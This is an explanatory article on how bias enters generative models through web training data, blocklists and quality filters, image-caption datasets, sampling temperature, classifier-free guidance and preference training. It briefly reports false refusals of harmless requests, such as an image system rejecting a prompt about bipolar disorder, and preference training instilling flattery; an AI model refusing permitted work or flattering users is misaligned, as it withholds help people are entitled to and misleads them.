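# Sources of bias in generative models: training data, dialect, refusals and generated images

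## What counts as bias in a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or speech after learning patterns from a large body of examples. ChatGPT, which writes text, and Midjourney, which makes pictures, run on such models. The examples come largely from the web and reflect the choices of the people who published them, such as which jobs they photographed women doing, whose English they printed, and which groups they insulted or never mentioned. A model can learn these patterns as it learns grammar or visual perspective, and the companies that train and sell it can introduce other biases. Researchers have looked for bias mainly in the associations and advice that language models produce, their treatment of dialect, the requests they refuse, and the people who appear in generated images.

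Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that their reasons for studying it were often vague or inconsistent. They asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias more basically, as a break in a symmetry that the context leads one to expect, and they accept that many biases are harmless. A language model may link "prostate" more strongly with "male" than with "female", which needs no correction, but they count the same imbalance for "doctor" as unfair. On their account, anyone who alleges bias should name the symmetry and explain why breaking it matters.

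A single picture of a male surgeon is not evidence for or against bias, because the pattern appears only across many pictures or answers. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, an article from bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, distinguishes how often a group appears from how the model portrays it. For example, an image model could draw as many women as men but show all the women at the edge of the meeting, taking notes.

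### From prompt to output

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose the text so far is "The nurse picked up" and the model gives "her" a probability of 60% and "his" 10%. If the program picks tokens at random in those proportions, it will write "her" six times as often as "his", although nobody wrote a rule about nurses. The probabilities reflect the training data and the effects of any later training.

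A text-to-image model begins with random noise. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that most current designs share. A text encoder turns the prompt into a long list of numbers. A second network gradually changes the noise to fit those numbers, working on a compressed version of the image to save computation. A decoder expands the result into a full picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can yield a man on one try and a woman on the next.

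Any of the three parts can bias the result. If the encoder has learned to place "doctor" close to "man", the bias exists before the model starts drawing the image. The second network may tend to produce whichever kind of person was most common in the training pictures. Smith and colleagues also suggest that compression can discard details that were rare in the data, such as some skin tones and facial features, and the decoder cannot restore them.

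### Where bias can enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build these systems, from data collection to the finished product. Bias can enter at any stage.

Bias can arise during data collection when some groups are overrepresented. Waters and Honenberger give the example of a set of face photographs in which more than half the faces are white, though white people make up perhaps 10 to 25% of the world's population. A model can also learn an injustice from accurate data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this *historical bias* and gives the example of Amazon's recruiting tool, an older kind of system that ranked job applicants. The records it learned from were correct, and removing the gendered terms did not help because the model used other clues in their place.

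A data filter is a rule or classifier that decides which of the documents or images a developer has collected will be kept. Many developers have scored their text with Perspective, a tool that rates how toxic a passage is, and dropped what it flagged. As *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) points out, this happens before the model is trained, so the model cannot learn from harmless text that the tool misjudged.

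During first training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts itself to predict them. A claim that appears ten thousand times influences the model more than one that appears ten times, whether or not it is true or fair.

A model trained only to continue text is a poor assistant. Developers therefore give it further training, called preference training, to produce answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate more highly. They usually build a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to train the first. This process passes the raters' tastes on to the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, lists several tastes unrelated to social groups, including a liking for long answers and flattery. A dislike of a dialect could be passed on in the same way.

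In **safety training**, developers also teach the model to decline some requests. Declining a harmless request is called a false refusal. Bias arises if false refusals affect some subjects or people more than others. Filters around the model can have the same effect. Smith and colleagues cite an image system that rejected the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" as a possible breach of its content policy.

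**Product layers.** Companies usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes precedence over what the user types. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developer writes one layer of instructions and a firm that builds an app on the model adds another. The user sees neither, and often nobody sees the whole set. The paper also finds that a fact about the user, such as religion, can change the output differently depending on whether it appears in the system prompt or in the user's message.

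An image product may change the user's request before it reaches the model, which is called prompt rewriting. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that changes "a doctor" to "a doctor who is Asian" for some pictures and "a doctor who is White" for others, in proportions the user can choose. A company can rewrite prompts this way without telling anyone. Two products that use the same model can therefore differ in the people they depict.

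### Three kinds of harm

In a finished product, it is hard to tell which of these stages produced a given skew, and several may have contributed. For that reason, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source testing toolkit Fairlearn, defines unfairness by its effect on people rather than by its cause or intent. The effect is enough to show that something is wrong, but the repair depends on the cause, since replacing training data takes far longer than deleting a bad instruction.

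*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022) sorts the harms described in 172 publications into categories, three of which recur throughout work on generative models.

*Representational harm* occurs when a model demeans a group or erases it. An image model demeans dark-skinned people if it draws them when the prompt is "a person stealing." In an example from Fairlearn, a text generator erases the female scientists of the 1800s by producing nothing when asked about them.

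*Allocative harm* denies people a job, a loan, a service or information that they need. For example, a language model that an employer uses to rank applications might place men above equally qualified women.

*Quality-of-service harm* means that the system works worse for some people than for others, even if it withholds nothing. For example, a voice assistant might mishear speakers with one accent far more often than speakers with another.

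The categories overlap. If a hiring system transcribes an applicant's spoken answers badly, the applicant gets worse service and may lose the job as a result. The categories also require different evidence. A set of images can be enough to show a representational harm, but showing an allocative harm requires a decision about a person.

### Three baselines

To call an output skewed, one has to compare it with something. That something is the baseline, and three are in common use.

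The simplest baseline is equal shares, called demographic parity in the technical literature. For example, pictures of any occupation should show half women and half men. A second baseline uses real-world statistics, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures on who does which job. The third is what the user asked for. A prompt for "a woman welding" has a right answer, and so does one that names a historical setting with known facts. Nizam and Davis extend this baseline to prompts that leave the matter open by letting the user set a target and measuring how closely the pictures match it.

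Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation. A user types the occupation's name into an image model, and 10 of the 100 pictures show a woman. The developer then changes the model, and 50 of the next 100 pictures show a woman.

| Baseline | Target | Before the change: 10 women | After the change: 50 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 40 too few | On target |
| Real-world statistics | 30 | 20 too few | 20 too many |
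| The user's request, which named only the occupation | None | No verdict | No verdict |

The original model is biased by either numerical baseline. The repair removed the bias completely when measured against equal shares, but when measured against the workforce, it replaced a shortfall of 20 with a surplus of 20. No model could satisfy both baselines, because the workforce baseline sets a target of 30 and equal shares sets a target of 50. The user's request doesn't determine the right target unless the user adds more detail. If the pictures were for a report on the occupation as it is today, the target would be 30; for a recruitment poster, it might well be 50. If the prompt had said "a woman", the results from both the original and repaired models would be badly wrong.

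Chance does not explain either result. A model with exactly a 30% chance of drawing a woman would almost never produce as few as 10 or as many as 50 in a hundred images. But an auditor who allowed a margin of only five, from 25 to 35, would fail that model about 23% of the time, even though it is exactly on target. Smith and colleagues complain that most studies of image models measure the distance to a target without defining an acceptable distance.

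There is also no single real-world statistic to compare a model's output with. Women make up about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image models, combines the two into a figure of 46% for "cleaner". *The Digital Mirror* (2025) groups occupations by Finnish figures, and some of them would fall into a different group in another country. Another option is to compare the output with the training data. Amplification means that the output is more skewed than the world or the training data, and a model can amplify one skew without amplifying the other. The model that drew 10 women amplified the imbalance in the workforce, but if only 10% of its training pictures of that occupation showed women, it reproduced the imbalance in its data without amplifying it.

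People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about what generated images should show. Someone who treats the images as a record of the world will want 30%. Someone who worries that they shape what viewers think is normal, and who sees the 30% as a product of past exclusion, has a reason to want 50% or more. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 people in the United States which share they preferred. About a quarter chose exactly the share they believed to be real, half chose another share that kept the same sex in the majority, and only 5% wanted equal numbers. These results are useful to a company, but they compare preferences with what people believed the shares to be, and the researchers say that a popular preference does not decide what is right.

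### The counterfactual test

There is often no statistic to compare advice, assessments and other text with, so researchers usually run a counterfactual test, in which they change only the sign of group membership in a prompt and compare the outputs with each other. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) keeps a user's request fixed and changes the user's name, drawing it from lists of names typical of one group or another. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, a difference between a single pair of outputs is weak evidence of bias, and researchers repeat the comparison over many prompts and names.

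The sign can be open or indirect. Overt bias appears when a group is named: ask about "a Black man" and "a white man" and compare the adjectives. Covert bias appears when a group is only signalled, for example by a name or a dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, use pairs like this one:

- "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"
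- "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"

The first line is in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. The second is in Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in US schools. The model must judge what the speaker is like, such as intelligent or lazy, and the test never mentions race. A model can do well on tests that name race and still do badly on this one. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) reports that preference training suppresses open stereotypes effectively. But raters who mark down an insulting sentence about a group may not notice a slightly lower estimate of someone who writes "I be".

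Covert signals are harder to interpret because they indicate more than one thing. A first name can suggest age and class as well as race. Dialect correlates with region and with the topics people write about, so Hofmann and colleagues ran their comparison both with pairs of texts that match in meaning and with pairs that do not.

Another problem with the test is that it treats identical output as the ideal. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that some differences between groups are real and relevant. The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer about both is wrong about one of them. They separate questions of fact, like this one, from questions of value, such as who should get a loan, where the tester has to say which values are at stake. Many tests neither check a fact nor specify values. They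 have a model complete "The woman worked as" without specifying whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be, which is the same dispute over baselines. Of 37 fairness tests for language models that Wang and colleagues examined, 32 were of a kind that a model could pass by ignoring group differences.

One test question concerns a shop that forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice where they reasonably can, so the shop has more freedom to ban a baseball cap than a hijab. A model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models make such errors because, although they may be able to recognise the relevant difference, they may fall back on equal treatment as the easier rule. Scores rose across four sets of test questions when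 the researchers had models identify the difference before deciding.

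## Whose words and pictures are in the training data?

Training data can misrepresent people in three ways. A group's own words and pictures may be missing. The data may include the group, but mostly as outsiders describe it or as a caricature. Or the data may accurately record a prejudice that people really expressed. Collecting more pages can help a group that is missing, but it makes the problem worse if most of the new pages caricature the group.

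### Where the text comes from

Developers of language models usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and add Wikipedia, books and news. Many do not publish their training data, so researchers study open collections instead. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, which holds 365 million documents from a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3% led to servers in the United States. India has the world's second-largest English-speaking population, yet it hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. The gap in authorship is probably smaller, because a Nigerian newspaper, for example, may rent space in an American data centre.

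The sources that developers trust most are even narrower. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) gathers evidence on who writes them. Wikipedia has always had more male than female editors, and its editors are less likely to come from rural areas. The ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are seven US presidents, two major figures in Christianity and Queen Victoria. Another common source is pages that users of the discussion site Reddit linked to and voted up. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male. In an open copy of that collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest contributors were British and American news organisations.

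### African American English in twelve collections

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open collections of mainly English text for AAE, taking samples from the four largest. They used a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, which other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data about race where the tweets came from. It estimates how closely a text resembles the English of different groups. Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAE if that was the classifier's likeliest label. Six of their results show the range:

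| Collection | Share labelled AAE | Per million documents |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages | 0.0009% | 9 |
| RedPajama | 0.007% | 70 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 700 |
| C4 without its word blocklist | 0.11% | 1,100 |
| Dolma | 0.12% | 1,200 |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | 1,800 |

RedPajama-v2 is a lightly filtered pool published so that others could test filters on it, while FineWeb-Edu is among the most strictly filtered datasets. The gap between their shares of African American English (AAE) documents suggests that filters remove AAE, but even in RedPajama-v2 fewer than 3 documents in 1,000 are labeled as AAE. Most of the scarcity must therefore arise earlier, in what people put on the web and what Common Crawl copies.

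Deas and colleagues call AAE underrepresented compared with the US population. That is a high baseline, because much of the English on the web comes from other countries and many people who speak AAE at home write SAE in public. But 70 documents in a million is less than a fair share even after any plausible adjustment for these factors.

The classifier also makes many mistakes. Three native speakers of AAE, all with some training in linguistics, read 1,054 of the texts it had flagged in C4. They found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts the classifier had given a 50 to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it had scored at 90% or more. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Even if the higher rate held throughout C4, the real share of AAE would be nearer 0.03% than 0.07%. The classifier may also have missed genuine AAE,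 which would raise the figure, but the annotators read only flagged texts and so could not check for this.

Much of the AAE in C4 poorly represents how its speakers write. The annotators judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and 70% of those did not look like human writing. The rest included text from company accounts that borrowed slang to sell things ("Ball out by clicking the link below") and forum posts with many exaggerated AAE features.

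Song lyrics make up another part of the text labelled AAE. About 12% of the documents with that label in C4, and nearly 15% in the version made without the blocklist, shared a run of eight tokens with a large collection of hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues regard these figures as minimums because the search misses censored words and altered spellings. Eight tokens is a short run, though, so some ordinary phrases will match by chance. Lyrics may be good AAE, but they are a poor guide to how someone would ask a chatbot about a medical symptom.

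The annotators also said that 24.5% of the C4 texts reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to write. These figures are much less reliable than the one for native authorship. The annotators largely agreed about who sounded like a native speaker, but they agreed about stereotypes no more often than expected by chance.

### Blocklists

C4's blocklist began as a list of words that a search engine should not suggest when completing a query. The makers of C4 dropped every page that contained any of them. The list includes "sex" and a form of the N-word that some Black speakers use without meaning it as an insult. Using the same classifier, Dodge and colleagues found that this rule removed 42% of the documents labelled AAE and 32% of those resembling the English of Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of those resembling the English of white Americans. Later counts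 by Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed 37% of AAE documents, while it removed about 8% of all documents.

The list also changed which kind of AAE remained in the data. Before filtering, the feature that Deas and colleagues detected most often was the missing "is" or "are", as in "he running", but it was far less common afterwards. Because the grammar of AAE varies by region and class, they suggest that the filter may affect some speakers more than others.

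Blocklists remove material that few people would want a model to imitate. The annotators found a lower share of inappropriate and stereotyped texts in the filtered version of C4. But of 100,000 removed documents that Dodge and colleagues sorted by topic, only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Text containing terms for sexual orientation was more likely to be removed than text containing terms for race or ethnicity. In a small sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage. Most of the pages in that sample were offensive or sexual, but the wrongly removed ones covered a subject on which a model needs some ordinary, matter-of-fact text.

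In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but, as a side effect, left groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested two word lists and two trained classifiers as filters on sentences from Common Crawl and compared the results by group. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans. The other list, made up of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of sentences mentioning Central Americans.

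These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. They show how the filters differ in the groups they flag, but they do not show that C4's list would remove three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences, and in 88.5% of cases they would have kept what a filter had flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate on ordinary text, because the researchers had chosen many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

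### How a quality filter chooses

Other filters score whole pages. To build a typical quality filter, a developer picks some approved sources, such as Wikipedia and books, and trains a classifier to tell them apart from random web pages. The classifier then scores every page by how closely it resembles the approved sources, and the developer drops some or all of the low-scoring pages.

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, by scoring each page. The filter gives a weight to each word and short run of words, adds up the weights on the page, and turns the total, *s*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Expressions common in the approved sources raise the score, and expressions more typical of the web at large lower it. The score doesn't measure whether the page is true or well argued. Writers who choose subjects or a tone that the approved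 sources rarely use are more likely to have their pages filtered out.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which they matched to census data. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but the effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, newspapers from schools in wholly urban counties scored about 7 points out of 100 higher than those in wholly rural counties, and scores rose by 1 point with each doubling of local house prices. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

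Subject matter affected scores far more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. Part of the wealthy schools' advantage may therefore come from what their students write about and how formally they write. The scores had little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored alike, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

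*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. It compared ten filters, some for quality and some for detecting English. One quality filter, trained to favour pages that Reddit users had linked to, removed 31% of home inspectors' pages when set to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. When set to keep only the top tenth, it kept 43% of game developers' pages.

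The language filters disproportionately removed pages from Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed a basic test for English. Some of the pages contained product or place names that the software did not recognise as English, and others repeated their content in a second language. The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. A country's economic output was not significantly related to its scores.

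Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including several recent ones that use a large language model to judge texts. They took texts from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier had labelled AAE with high confidence and an equal number that resembled white Americans' English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE texts lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their approved source, so using Wikipedia as the standard does not always put AAE at a disadvantage.

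This evidence is weaker than it appears. The AAE texts were those that the classifier had scored at 80% or more, and in C4 the annotators found AAE features in fewer than a third of such texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the test partly measured how filters treat lists of search terms. The AAE texts were also about a third shorter on average. A second test used tweets, lyrics and transcripts of conversations, which are more likely to be AAE. Eleven filters scored the conversations highest, which suggests that they do not reject everyday AAE wholesale, but this test included no SAE for comparison. Conversation transcripts are also scarce online, so Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

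### Prejudice that the data records

Text that passes every filter can still carry prejudice. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to a model derived from one trained on C4, each asking it to choose between people of two ethnicities. One example described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman on the same course and asked which of them drove badly. Among 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" received some of the most favourable answers and "Arab" some of the least favourable. The researchers then found that 73.2% of the emotionally coloured words in C4 paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% in those mentioning "Arab".

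The difference varied by publisher. It was 7.5 percentage points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. The word count is a crude measure of prejudice, since a sympathetic report on a war will contain many negative words. Dodge and colleagues showed that these paragraphs have the same skew as the model's answers, but not that they caused those answers. They also showed that a developer's choice of sources affects which attitudes the training data contains.

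### What captions say about people

Image models learn from pictures paired with captions. On the web, the caption is usually alt text, a short description that a website adds for search engines and for people who cannot see the picture. The person in the picture rarely writes this description.

LAION-400M is an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and for years nobody knew in detail whom it showed. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find nearly 200 million people in it. Three models labelled the apparent sex and race or ethnicity of people in a sample. The researchers trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed, then used them to label everyone else. To check the labels, two people judged 648 images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.638 with the classifier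 and 0.654 with each other. The classifier is thus about as reliable as a human observer, but human observers often disagree about race and don't know how the person in the picture identifies.

Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related or negative content. This skew can come from which arrests newspapers illustrated and which other pictures of the same groups went unpublished, even when the caption about an arrest accurately describes its photograph. These pairings also predict much of the gender bias in models trained on the collection.

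Filtering can widen the gaps. Many developers use CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits its picture, and discard poor matches. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) tested this on DataComp CommonPool, another web collection, and found that the filter removed a larger share of the data connected with LGBTQ+ people, women and non-Western regions, often the same groups that were already scarce. The filter kept more from stock-photo sites and school materials. Lucy and colleagues, who cite the work, add that it was more likely to exclude older women and younger men.

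### How removing sexual images removed women

In 2022, OpenAI published the clearest account of a filter creating a bias, when it described how it had prepared the training data for its image model DALL·E 2. It trained classifiers to find sexual and violent pictures and set them to catch nearly all of them, accepting many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

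To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the other produced almost only men. Although the filters were applied only to the pictures, they made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected two causes: the web may show women in sexualised settings more often than men, and the classifiers may have been more likely to label a picture of a woman as sexual.

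Those percentages are smaller than the change in the generated pictures. If the captions had originally contained 100 mentions of each word, 86 of "woman" and 94 of "man" would remain, lowering women's share from 50% to about 48%. Either the losses were concentrated in the training pictures that mattered for "a ceo", or the model amplified a small imbalance. We can't tell which from the word counts.

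OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one. Counting each remaining dog twice during training restores the balance. To do this without naming every group, OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether a picture came from the full or the filtered data. A picture given an 80% probability of coming from the full data received a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With the weights applied, "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original frequency, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The method corrects only the imbalance the filter introduced, and even the unfiltered model drew more male chief executives than female ones.

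For its next model, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to reduce the bias against drawing women (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). The people in pictures from an early trial were mainly white, young and female, which suggests that older women were scarce even though women overall no longer were.

### Women shown as younger than men

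The web had the same skew long before image models were trained on it. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on every platform, although census data show no systematic age difference between the sexes in the US workforce. In sales, women were older than men on average in every census year examined, but in Google's images of sales occupations the men were older.

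Observers may underestimate women's ages, so the researchers also used pictures of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google's images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Those ages are correct, so checking every record for errors would not remove the distortion. It comes from whom the entertainment industry employs and whom people photograph.

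The gap was wider in occupations with higher status and pay, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.1. The pattern also appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, words for kinds of people that were more closely associated with men also tended to be more closely associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

People pick up the association between women and youth from pictures. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some searched Google for images of occupations, chose a picture for each, and then estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who chose a picture of a woman gave estimates that were on average 5.46 years lower than those who chose a picture of a man for the same occupation.

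Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether the same assumption would appear in a language model's output. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini, a small model then available in ChatGPT, write résumés for 54 occupations. In the main part of the test they used 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. They requested 20 résumés for every combination of name and job, 34,560 in all, with prompts that were otherwise identical. The women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

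They next asked the model to score nearly 40,000 résumés from 1 to 100, including these and others it had written without a prescribed name. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The differences were small, with average scores for both sexes in the mid to high 90s. Some of the women's disadvantage came from the shorter experience the model had given them when it generated the résumés. Real résumés would supply their own dates, which would remove that part of the problem but not the tendency to reward age more in men.

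## How does a skew in the data grow in the output?

A language model that had learned its training data perfectly would copy a skew without enlarging it. Suppose that in the data "his" follows "The engineer parked" 60 times for every 40 times "her" does. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If the model gives "his" a probability of *q* and "her" a probability of 1 − *q*, its average penalty is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *q* is 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the frequency in the data.

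That frequency is conditional on the context, so "The engineer, a mother of two, parked" has a different one. Image models likewise learn which pictures go with a particular caption, and two captions about the same job can go with pictures of different people.

If the model's own split is 60/40, something else must explain an 80/20 split in its output. Three well-understood candidates are the way a program picks words, guidance in image models, and preference training.

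### Picking the next word

Many programs adjust the learned probabilities before they pick a word, usually with a setting called temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the program squares the probabilities, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, or about 69% and 31% after rescaling. At zero, it always picks the likelier word, "his". Temperatures above 1 narrow the gap, to about 55% and 45% at a temperature of 2.

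Another control, top-p, keeps only the most likely words whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. Because it drops the rarest words, a threshold of 90% leaves a 60/40 split unchanged but turns a 92/8 split into 100/0.

These controls have little effect once a model is nearly certain. If it gives "his" a probability of 99.9%, raising the temperature to 1.25 lowers that only to 99.6%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the narrow answers of instruction-tuned models to the instruction tuning rather than the decoding controls.

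### Guidance in image models

At each step of a drawing, an image model's network estimates how much of the current picture is noise to be removed. In the method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, the network makes this estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then combines the two:

ε̃ = (1 + *w*) · ε(*z*, *c*) − *w* · ε(*z*)

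Here *z* is the noisy picture, *c* the prompt, ε the network's estimate and *w* the strength of the guidance. When *w* is zero, only the estimate made with the prompt is used. A larger *w* pushes the picture further from what the network would have produced without a prompt.

Guidance draws pictures with probability roughly proportional to p(*z*|*c*) · p(*c*|*z*)^*w*. The first factor is how common the picture is for that prompt. The second is how confidently a classifier could guess the prompt from the picture, so guidance favours pictures that are unlikely to fit any other prompt. A picture of a lawyer in a suit beside law books becomes more likely than it was without guidance, and one of a lawyer in a raincoat at a bus stop becomes less likely, so the pictures vary less.

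A simplified case shows how guidance changes the split between men and women. Suppose 60% of the pictures captioned "lawyer" show men, and men make up half of all pictures. By Bayes' rule, p(*c*|*z*) is proportional to p(*z*|*c*)/p(*z*), which is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. With *w* = 1 the shares become 69% men and 31% women, and with *w* = 3 they become 84% and 16%. But if men made up 70% of all pictures, they would be less common among lawyers than overall, and guidance with *w* = 1 would bring the split to about 49/51. Guidance increases the share of whichever group is more common under the prompt than in pictures overall, even if that group is a minority in both. Real guidance works on whole pictures over many steps, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

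Ho and Salimans tried guidance strengths from 0 to 4 on small pictures of objects and animals. The generated set resembled real photographs most closely at 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the size of the pictures, but a score for how recognisable individual pictures are kept rising up to a strength of 4. The researchers compared this trade-off to sampling at a low temperature and warned that the loss of variety could do harm where part of the data is underrepresented. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the same loss in an artificial example, where guided samples gather in the middle of the data and the outliers disappear.

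Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested whether stronger guidance enlarges a known skew. They trained models on deliberately biased collections, including coloured digits and a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The skew in the output rose with guidance strength, from below the level in the training data to above it, even though the trained model stayed the same.

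The number of drawing steps also affected the skew. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the stereotyped share of pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, varied between 94.9% and 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. Across that range, the share of other pictures falls from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter as many. Picture quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped rising. Roos and colleagues did not measure the skew in Stable Diffusion's own training pictures of lawyers, so this result shows that settings change the bias, not that the model amplified its data.

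### Preference training

Preference training pushes a model towards answers with a high score from the reward model, written R(*y*) for an answer *y*. From this score, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. When β is small, the model can move further from the original with little penalty.

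*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation. Call the original probability π₀(*y*) and the new one π(*y*). At the best trade-off, a small change in the probability of any answer gains nothing, which gives

R(*y*) − β(log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Solving for the new probability gives

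π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(R(*y*)/β)

The new probability is the original one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the likelier one scores 0.1 higher, then with β = 0.1 the ratio between them is multiplied by exp(1), or about 2.72. The ratio rises from 1.5 to about 4.1, and the split goes from 60/40 to about 80/20. With β = 0.05, the split would be about 92/8.

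Unlike a low temperature, preference training does not automatically favour the majority. If the two answers score the same, the split stays at 60/40. If the rarer answer scores 0.1 higher, its share rises to 64%, so a developer can use preference training to reduce a skew. But raters may themselves favour familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer answers the original model already found likely, even among equally correct ones. If that preference adds α · log π₀(*y*) to the reward, the formula raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, it squares them, as a temperature of 0.5 does. Collecting more ratings from people with the same preference would not remove this bias.

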